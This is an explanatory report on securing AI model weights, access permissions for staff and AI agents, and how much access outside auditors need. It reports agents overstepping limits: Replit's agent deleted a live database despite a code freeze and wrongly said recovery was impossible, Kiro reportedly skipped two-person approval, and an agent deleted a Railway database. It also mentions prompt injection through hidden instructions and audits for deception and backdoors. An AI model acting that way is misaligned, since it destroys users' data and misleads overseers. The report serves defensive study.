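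A strict limit on outgoing data also restricts honest users. RAND suggests that at SL4 the data leaving a protected site each year should total no more than, for example, 5% of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A user who receives ten pages of text a day, at 500 words a page and six bytes a word, uses about 11 megabytes a year. The site could therefore serve about 4,600 such users, while a popular chatbot has many millions. The company could spread its users over many sites, but it would have to guard a copy of the weights at each one.

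This helps explain why the experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some said the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others said they were ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Both sides could be right about different systems, since a research cluster sends out much less data than a public chatbot.

Compressing the answers would let a company serve more people under the same limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes going further with the most capable models. A weaker model would talk to the user and ask the stronger model short questions, and the stronger model could send back only a few bits. The weaker model would then write the full answer. A thief who broke into the stronger model's servers would have very little outgoing traffic in which to hide the stolen weights.

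### The fifth level and its cost to research

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has since tried to work out what SL5 would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company managers, chip suppliers and national security officials among the participants. In March 2026 the group released a first draft of a standard, written by Thiergart and colleagues as an addition to NIST's general catalogue of controls. The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

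The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The company would put its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and with no connection to the internet. Only approved, signed code could run there. Ordinary research would take place on a wider network, also cut off from the internet. Hardware would limit what could pass from the enclave to that network.

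The draft gives no figure for the limit, which would depend on the size of the model. To stay under the limit, researchers could remove a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. They could also have the most capable model write only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

Training one model in several buildings would be much harder because the buildings have to keep exchanging gradients. These contain one number for every weight, so a full exchange is about as large as the model. Over a link of 100 kilobits per second, an exchange of a trillion one-byte numbers would take 2.5 years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry the data between buildings on encrypted drives once a day, but they call this speculative and say such training may be infeasible.

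They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with interviews and close monitoring at the highest level, but a company lacks many of a government's powers to investigate people. Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5 would involve more help from the government.

Even SL3 and SL4 would slow researchers down. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights, so none of the restricted interfaces described above would allow these tools. Common machine-learning software would probably fail the SL4 security review because it depends on many other programs. The company would have to spend heavily on securing it or write its own.

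Anthropic requires extra review of some changes to sensitive code. It says this has not significantly slowed engineering, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. But this is the company's own judgement, given without figures, and extra review is a much milder measure than an isolated network.

### What the companies promise

In May 2025, Anthropic gave details of how it protects its model weights when it introduced stricter safeguards called ASL-3. By then it had added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The safeguards cover criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" insiders or state hackers who target Anthropic specifically.

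Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their position rather than their skill, and includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It therefore does not claim that its safeguards would stop the employees who could most easily take the weights, and on this point the safeguards fall short of SL3. Two-person approval should still make it harder for these employees to take them.

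Anthropic aims to limit outgoing data enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The company called its limits "preliminary" and gave no figure for them, so outsiders cannot work out how long a thief would need. Setting up the limits had also helped Anthropic learn how data was leaving its systems, which it had to find out first.

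The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Statement on weight security | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Commitment in a voluntary policy |
| Complete ambitious research projects on security | Public goal |
| Reach roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research | Recommendation to the industry |
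| Have outsiders review its reports on risk | Aim, with a requirement in some cases |

Anthropic argues that it cannot promise the industry-wide measures alone, because careful companies would fall behind careless ones, which would then set the pace of development. For weight theft, this argument is strongest when several companies have equally good models, since a thief will target the company with the worst security. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, whose weights are worth stealing however well its competitors protect theirs.

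Anthropic had begun two of the research projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its goals. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the goals are not commitments. Anthropic also says they are not commitments, but promises to grade itself on them publicly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends security levels from RAND's scale, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It also warns that one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not follow. OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. All three companies describe broadly the same approach,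 but their statements don't show which applies it most strictly.

Company promises to limit access are easier to find than outside checks on them. Anthropic holds certificates such as ISO 27001, which has no specific control for weights. It also pays outside experts to attack its systems, and says that auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but not what they were. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewer. Outsiders could better judge a company's controls if it published how much data a hired team managed to get out and how long the company took to notice.

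### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks began outside the company that made the model. In February 2023 Meta started sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

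| Case | What got out | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | The weights of LLaMA | Giving researchers an interface instead of a copy |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of a model's weights | An interface, or weights that only approved hardware could decrypt |
| Microsoft, found in 2023 | 38 terabytes of internal files | A link that could open only the intended files |
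| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of how its technology worked | Fewer people and less detail in the forum; stronger login checks might have helped |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential files on AI chips and software | Narrower access to files; blocking uploads to personal accounts |

Two-person approval inside Meta or Mistral would not have prevented the leaks, because both companies had deliberately given the weights to outsiders. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found watermarks cheap and reasonably hard to remove. They can help a company find out who leaked a model and may deter others from leaking.

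Microsoft's leak was a failure of least privilege. Its AI researchers had published a link so that people could download some open-source material, which required only read access to one folder. The link let anyone who used it read, change or delete files in the entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, taken over about a year. Ding had let a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

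The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, and did not include a model's weights. Most of the measures in this section would have done little to protect the files, because Ding needed many of them for his job and did not have to ask for access. The files were also tiny compared with a model. Even at 100 kilobits per second, a 1-megabyte document takes 80 seconds to send.

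RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the secret methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways of stealing them and defines five security levels to match those for weights. Such knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. RAND concludes that it is harder to protect than weights, but that companies can still reduce the risk substantially. Most leading AI companies may already be taking the steps required at the lower levels.

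These cases are a poor guide to how often thefts happen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company may also not notice a theft, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

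## How are permissions assigned to people, software and AI agents?

Organisations usually attach permissions to roles, grant the riskiest ones only on request and for a limited time, and remove those that nobody needs any more. Programs and AI agents, like people, need their own accounts. An agent should also have fewer permissions than the person it works for, because otherwise one bad command can damage anything that person can change.

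### A bank's permission table

In this example, adapted from Sotiropoulos's guide, a bank trains its own fraud detector. In the guide, a software company builds it. Data engineers prepare the data, model engineers train and improve the detector, and software testers check the programs around it. A branch analyst is a general user who investigates payments the detector has blocked.

Three of the roles belong to software. The training pipeline trains the model, the live service scores customers' payments as they come in, and the coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests code.

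In the table below, "read" includes copying and "change" includes deleting. "Add" means creating new entries or versions without altering old ones. "Run" means using the model without being able to copy it. "On request" means the person has to ask each time and the permission expires.

| Role | Raw transactions | Anonymised test set | Training set | Weights | Logs | Prediction interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
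| Data custodian | None | Read | None | None | Read | None |
| Data engineer | Read | Read, change | Read, change | None | None | None |
| Model engineer | Read on request | Read | Read on request | Run | Read on request | Run a test copy |
| Software tester | None | Read | None | None | None | Run a test copy |
| Training pipeline | None | None | Read | Read, add | Add | None |
| Live service | None | None | None | Read | Add | Provides it |
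| Coding agent | None | Read | None | None | None | Run a test copy |
| Branch analyst | None | None | None | None | None | Run |

Several of these cells are debatable. The custodian decides who may see the raw transactions but cannot open them, because the decision depends on why someone wants access and seldom on what a particular record contains. This works only if the system also stops custodians from approving their own requests. The custodian can open the test set to check that it is anonymous.

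Data engineers can read the raw transactions at any time because they use them every week to build the other two datasets. Requiring approval each time would add little protection and would get the approver used to saying yes.

Like the company in Sotiropoulos's guide, the bank separates access to the training data from permission to tune the model. A model engineer starts a training job, and the pipeline reads the data. But an engineer sometimes needs to see examples to work out why the detector misses a kind of fraud, so the table allows model engineers to read the data on request. If they need it every day, the bank should change the table.

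The live service has to load the weights to run the model, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to copy them. The bank can't withhold that permission, but it can stop the service from changing the weights or opening the training set. The pipeline can add a new version of the weights, but someone has to approve the release before that version replaces the one in use.

Access to the logs also needs to be restricted. The live service records the payments it has scored, so a programmer who can read its log sees much the same data as in the raw transactions, even if the bank restricts access to the original records. The pipeline and the live service can only add log entries, so an intruder who controls them cannot erase the evidence.

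A branch analyst's only permission, to score payments with the fraud detector, still needs limits. Sotiropoulos warns that someone could misuse a fraud detector to monitor a person's spending, and recommends watching for unusual numbers of high-risk queries, which may come from someone testing what the detector lets through. The bank can reduce both risks by letting analysts score only the payments in cases it has assigned to them.

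The coding agent's row is the most misleading. The agent appears to have almost no access, but it writes code for the training pipeline, which can read the training set and the weights. If the bank ran that code without checking it, one added line could use the pipeline's permissions to copy the training set to another server. Code from a human programmer carries the same risk. The bank therefore lets the agent propose changes to the pipeline but requires a person to approve them before they run.

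### From inventory to removal

The bank needs several other steps to make the table work:

1. It lists its assets. ETSI requires an inventory that includes how the assets depend on one another. Sotiropoulos suggests recording each model's version, source, training datasets and retraining. The bank is most likely to miss copies on laptops and old test systems.
2. It classifies each asset by the harm that a leak or a change could do. ETSI makes data custodians responsible for ensuring that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data it was trained on.
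3. It defines the roles and fills in the table.
4. It separates the environments, so that a tester's account has no network route to the live database. If someone then gives the tester a permission by mistake, the tester still cannot use it.
5. It sets up a way to request temporary access.
6. It logs access and looks at the results. Sotiropoulos recommends alerts for unusual access to sensitive data, and for any update to a model or dataset outside the normal process.
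7. It reviews the permissions at intervals and removes those that people no longer need.

ETSI does not set an interval for the last step. In Sotiropoulos's guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to weekly where the risk is high, and quarterly or yearly where it is lower. The bank might check access to raw transactions every week and access to the prediction interface once a year.

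Removing a person's access is fairly easy to organise because the personnel department knows when someone leaves, but nobody sends a notice when a program falls out of use. The bank may replace a training pipeline and forget its account, which can still read the training set years later. Every service identity should therefore have a named employee responsible for it. When that employee leaves, the bank has to name a successor or close the account.

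ETSI requires organisations that retire a model or system to involve the data custodians and securely delete its data and configuration details. Deleting only the account could leave the data in place.

### One request for raw records

A precise permission limits which files someone can open, what they can do with them, which network they can connect from and how long the access lasts. Microsoft (2023) lists these four limits for links to its cloud storage, and they also work well as the fields on a data request form.

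Suppose the bank's detector starts to miss a type of fraud that involves refunds. Marta, a model engineer, cannot reproduce the problem with the anonymised test set because it gives only the day of each payment. The fraud seems to depend on the minutes between a purchase and its refund. Her request goes through six stages:

1. On Monday morning Marta asks to read all of October's refunds, about 90,000 records, for two weeks. She explains why the test set is not good enough.
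2. The custodian narrows the request to the 600 refunds that the detector missed, for three days. Marta needs to see which payments used the same card, so the records keep a code for each card but leave out names and card numbers.
3. The system puts the 600 records in a folder in the training environment. Marta's account can read the folder there but cannot download it, and the permission ends on Thursday morning.
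4. On Tuesday Marta tries to open the full table of refunds. The system refuses and alerts the custodian, who phones her. She wants legitimate refunds for comparison, so the custodian adds 600 of them and leaves the deadline as it was.
5. On Thursday the permission expires and the system deletes the folder. Marta also deletes the charts and notes in which individual payments are recognisable.
6. Marta describes the pattern to a data engineer, who adds ten invented refunds with the same timing to the test set.

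Multiplying the number of records by the number of days gives one way to compare Marta's request with the permission she got. She asked for 1.26 million record-days and received at most 3,600, a reduction of at least 99.7%. She still found the fault, although she had to explain herself twice.

The fourth stage also shows that an alert is not proof of wrongdoing. Marta had a good reason to want more data, and the custodian could find that out in a short call. If custodians treated every refused attempt as misconduct, engineers would request far too much access at the start to avoid alerts.

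The last stage lets the next programmer who works on refunds use invented records. It is easy to skip because Marta has already solved her problem, but without it the bank would probably receive the same request again.

### How the scheme breaks down

Permissions accumulate when people change jobs. Suppose a data engineer becomes a model engineer and keeps the old role. Data engineers can change the training set, and model engineers can start a training job. Someone with both roles can plant false examples and train the detector on them without involving anyone else. Reviewing each role separately won't reveal this problem, so the bank also needs a list of roles that one person may not hold together.

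Shared accounts hide who did what, and they also make it harder to remove one person's access. If six testers use one login and one of them leaves, the bank has to give the other five a new password. That is a nuisance, so someone puts it off, and the former colleague can still log in.

Exceptions can also become routine. Most companies need an emergency role that lets an engineer repair a live system without waiting for approval. A manager can ask about each use if there are only two a year, but if there are 20 a week, nobody will look closely, and an intruder's use of the role will seem normal. Frequent use usually means that the ordinary roles lack a permission people need. Adding it to the right role is safer than letting engineers rely on the emergency role.

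### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

Anyone who holds a storage key can get in without a role, bypassing the whole table. The Microsoft leak in the previous section happened this way. In July 2020 the company's AI researchers published a link to some image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link contained a token, a signed code that gave access to Microsoft's cloud storage. The person who creates such a token chooses its limits. Wiz, the security company that discovered the mistake, describes what this one allowed in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

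| Limit | What the task needed | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The published models | The whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files |
| Operations | Reading | Reading, changing and deleting |
| Time | As long as the models were public | Until October 2051 |

The private files included passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft found no customer data among them.

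The permission to change files could have done more harm than the leak. The models were in a format that can run code when opened. An attacker could have replaced them with infected versions, which people would have downloaded from a source they trusted. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes other Microsoft tokens whose permissions were too broad, which could have let attackers replace releases of the PC Manager program.

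The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody extended it by 30 years. An expiry date is supposed to make people ask whether they still need access, but it can't do that if they can renew a permission for decades without anyone else's approval. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, almost three years after the researchers had published it.

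The mistake was hard to see from inside the company. A user's own computer creates this type of token, so the storage service keeps no list of them. An administrator who checked the account would have found that it was private. Microsoft's scanner for such links in its public code detected this one, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

Microsoft now recommends that these links last an hour or less. That suits a program that can request a new link whenever it needs one, but makes little sense for a public download. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account works better there, because a badly made link could then expose only files meant for the public. The bank could do the same with anything it shares externally.

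It is not clear how common such mistakes are. Wiz says organisations often use tokens that last a very long time or never expire, but it gives no figure, and it sells software that finds such tokens.

The bank can look for excess permissions by comparing those it has granted with those people have used. If a role has 40 permissions and logs show its members used 10 in the past 90 days, the other 30 are worth reviewing. Some may still be necessary. Permission to restore a backup, for example, can go unused for years and then be essential, so the bank might make it available on request instead of removing it.

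### Separate accounts for software

The bank's table shows why NIST's draft outline suggests giving each program its own identity. If the pipeline and the live service shared an account, that account would need the permissions of both. The live service takes requests from outside the training environment, so it is more exposed to attack. An intruder who took over the service could read the training set, which the service never uses.

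NIST also expects people and programs to need different permissions at different stages of a model's life. Suppose the bank retrains its detector for six hours every week, so the pipeline needs the training set only 3.6% of the time. If the system grants access when a job starts and withdraws it when the job ends, a stolen pipeline account cannot be used to read the data during the rest of the week.

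Coding agents are harder to fit into this scheme. A pipeline repeats the same few operations, so the bank can list them in advance, but an agent chooses its own steps and the bank cannot predict them all. At some AI companies, agents now write most of the code, so this problem affects much of their development work.

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires companies that build or operate an AI system to grant it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks. Sotiropoulos advises extreme care in setting up accounts for agents, because agents are not fully predictable and an attacker may be able to manipulate them. The risk assessment should cover everything the model might do, including actions its designers did not intend.

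To do this, the guide suggests that the organisation list every tool the agent can use and its permissions, then ask a security specialist what harm someone could do with them. It also suggests considering what would happen if the agent used the tools in the wrong order. With 10 tools, there are 90 ways to use one and then a different one. Each tool may be safe alone, but an agent that can read customers' complaints and also send messages outside the bank could leak private information.

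### Why an agent should not inherit its user's permissions

The easiest way to set up an agent is to run it under its user's account. The agent can then do anything the user can do, and nobody has to design a new role. This is convenient for a programmer working on a private project, but risky at a company.

A user's permissions cover all the tasks in that person's job, while an agent usually works on one of them. An agent can also carry out hundreds of commands before anyone reads the first. If it reads a document containing hidden instructions from an attacker, it may follow them with all of the user's permissions. The log will show only the user's name, so the company may not be able to tell who or what gave a command.

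An agent can also bypass two-person approval if a company treats it as part of its user and lets it inherit that person's permissions. This may have happened at Amazon in December 2025, when a cloud service that helps customers track their costs was briefly interrupted. Gizmodo, summarising a Financial Times report, said that changes proposed by Amazon's coding agent Kiro normally need approval from two people. In this case, Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it and made the change without approval.

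Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The two accounts differ on the part AI played, but in both the permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

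An AI agent can act against its instructions, so its permissions need to be limited too. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

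The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. If it had only had read permission, it could not have deleted anything, even if it misunderstood or ignored the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change the code.

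Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible. A company investigating such an incident needs logs that the agent cannot edit, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

In 2026 an AI agent deleted a production database on the hosting service Railway using a token that covered a whole account, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Separate databases for development and live data would probably have prevented the deletion, since the agent was doing development work and did not need the live data. They are less useful when an agent's task is to update a live database, and the company then needs a way to undo mistakes.

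Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that its website already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Other companies should check for the same gap, because their safeguards may be designed for people who click buttons, while agents often send commands directly.

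### Giving an agent part of a user's access

In comments to NIST that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy published, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition recommend that people be able to authorise an agent for a specific task without giving it broad access or their own login details. One way to design this is to give the agent only the permissions that appear on three lists:

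agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent role's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "and also in". The user's list is necessary because an agent can have more access than its user. Suppose the bank ran one agent for all its staff, with a data engineer's permissions. A software tester who cannot open raw transactions could ask the agent for an example of a failed payment and receive a real one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent acts on behalf of a user who has less access than it does.

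Marta can read 1,200 real refunds for three days, but her coding agent cannot open the folder, because the agent has its own list of permissions and its role does not include raw transactions. If she wants the agent's help, she has to ask the custodian separately. The custodian then has a different risk to consider, because the agent's model may run on an AI company's servers. If it does, anything the agent reads could leave the bank, even though Marta herself cannot download it.

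The task's permission list keeps the agent from using access that its role has but the task doesn't need. For example, an agent correcting the spelling on a screen doesn't need to open the test set, even though the data is anonymised.

An agent with tight limits may lack a permission it needs and stop halfway through a long task, and an impatient user may respond by giving it full access. The agent can instead ask the user to authorise each action, as Kiro does by default, but someone who sees 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. The bank can largely avoid both problems by giving the agent a separate environment that contains only invented or anonymised data. The agent can do almost anything there without asking, and a person checks its work before it goes into the live system.

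Agents also use far more accounts than people do. If 200 developers each give an agent five tasks a day, with a new account for each task, the bank creates 250,000 accounts in a year of 250 working days. Nobody can review them individually, so the system has to close each account when its task ends, and reviewers have to concentrate on the few roles that give the accounts their permissions.

Common standards for assigning permissions to AI agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments.

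In a post based on those comments, NIST notes that many of the problems with agents' access have troubled identity management for decades. Without waiting for the result, the bank can give each agent its own account, replace permanent keys with short-lived ones and keep development agents away from the live database.

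## Who outside the company should get the weights?

Most people need a model's answers and have no use for its weights. Those who do need to hold weights can often use an existing open-weight model. Independent researchers and auditors often need more access than a chat window gives, but they could usually do their work on the company's machines without taking a copy. The weakness is that the company decides what outsiders may check.

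### The case for open weights

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

Yang, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises the signatories' arguments. They think open weights strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can break into them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can see. They think relying on a few such models makes these risks worse. They would deal with illicit distillation through targeted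 laws and contracts. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

Open weights also help independent research. Most academic work on evaluating AI has used models with open weights, data and methods, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A researcher with a copy of the weights can study the model without anyone's permission and publish unwelcome results without losing access. The copy also stays the same, so another team can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a company may update or retire a hosted model within months.

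Privacy and independence from a single supplier matter more to organisations that use AI in their daily work. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can keep patients' questions in-house and go on using the model if the maker raises its prices, goes bankrupt or switches off the hosted version.

The hospital's needs are a good reason for capable open-weight models to exist, but they do not require every company to publish its best model, because the hospital only needs one that summarises letters well enough. The research argument does apply to the most capable models, because researchers cannot always study the dangers of those models on weaker ones.

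### The case for withholding the most capable models

A company that publishes weights can no longer monitor their use, enforce safeguards or recall the copies. Shevlane (2022) adds in *Structured Access* that the danger is hard to predict and can change after release, for instance when someone builds a tool that makes the model more useful to criminals. Sending weights only to trusted people only partly solves these problems, because any recipient can pass the file on.

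Publishing only part of a model does not solve this. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them everything, including the offensive replies. Shevlane concludes that developers cannot limit people to harmless uses by choosing how much technical information to release.

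Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without possessing it. A file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A company can lend the tool while keeping the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without giving the visitor the building. This takes two kinds of control:

- **Use controls** govern who may use the model and for what. A company that does not want its model to diagnose patients can train it to decline, or can refuse customers who plan to use it that way.
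- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of a model offered without its weights. Approved users reached it through a website or an API, and OpenAI had to approve the applications other companies built on it. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that stopping others from reproducing a model is now the hardest part of controlling access.

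### What governments and companies wanted in 2026

The companies were less divided than the letter first made them seem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it at first, but OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. Anthropic opposed blanket bans, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). But a company can oppose a blanket ban and still want limits on the most capable models, so this does not settle the hardest cases.

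The US government has concentrated on testing closed models. An executive order of June 2026 lets it access certain models in the 30 days before their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that in August the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for voluntary testing that exempts open-weight models. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the plan covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and the government might add an open-weight model later if its abilities improved sharply.

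This exemption is hard to justify because publishing weights is permanent, which makes testing before release more important for open-weight models than for closed ones. It is reasonable only while open-weight models remain clearly weaker than closed models that the government has already tested. Outsiders cannot judge the details because the White House had not published the plan by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

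The US government may also be choosing who can use the newest closed models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations got access, as Anthropic and OpenAI used to do themselves. A White House official said the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

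### Between chat and full download

A company can offer outsiders several kinds of access without giving them a copy. The table starts with the most limited.

| Access | Tasks it permits | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Trying the model as a customer would | Very little from one user |
| Sampling through an API, with a choice of settings | Large tests of accuracy, bias and refusals; searching for prompts that defeat the safeguards | Distillation |
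| Output probabilities | Measuring abilities and tendencies with fewer queries | Details of the model's design |
| Retraining through an API | Finding out whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden | A version without safeguards, which a thief could use through a stolen account |
| Inspection of internals on the company's machines | Looking for hidden behaviour; using gradients to find weaknesses | Enough numbers to rebuild parts of the model, if the limits are badly designed |
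| Full download | All of these, without supervision or a time limit | Permanent loss of control |

Testers learn more from sampling if the company also provides a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the tester cannot tell whether it could have given a correct explanation.

Output probabilities save testers a lot of repetition. Suppose that a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who asks the question 100 times and counts the answers will have a typical error of

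√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

Reducing the error to 1 percentage point takes 2,100 attempts, but a single query that returns probabilities gives the 30% directly. This saves fewer attempts with models that reason at length before they answer, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model happened to write.

Inspecting a model's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks a certain fault. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to detect whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so is unlikely to pander to them. Such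 methods are imperfect, since a better classifier might succeed.

An auditor can examine a model without holding its weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access to internals on a closed model. Companies had at various times offered outsiders the lower levels of access, including the ability to retrain a model or see its output probabilities.

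### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so queries can reveal faults but can't show that a model has none. Auditors who can only send queries also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, which matters if an attacker later gets past the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct its answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

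They also want auditors to have documents, source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. These don't require access to the weights, but they can reveal things that questioning would not. Other researchers found child abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the data.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. But in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also describe access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited", and think auditors will need it more as query-based tests reach their limits.

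In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard query access as the minimum for an informative audit, but point out that it shows how the system behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They also ask which audits need more than queries.

Cen later helped study this question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how deep its access to the model went.

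In the first audit, the probes estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the models reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

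The second audit looked for cheating by the company. Each probe had to tell whether the company had reported the model's real answer to a question or substituted the model's answer to a different question. Probes that saw only the answers scored 0.50 however many queries they had, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the model's raw output score raised this by 0.08 on average, and access to its hidden layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

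The third audit tested how well the probes could detect lies told by four open-weight language models. They scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Adding more layers barely improved the score. But the best-equipped probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. An auditor with full access could therefore still miss a kind of deception that nobody had anticipated.

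These results support giving access according to the task. Someone checking a hiring system for bias may only need to run many queries, while someone looking for deception may need activations from one layer, which is far less access than having the weights. The evidence is limited because the first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, and none of the three tested access to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a team with access to both the weights and the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

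More queries cannot always make up for shallow access, either. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, which are very hard to find from outside even with the full training dataset.

Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail.

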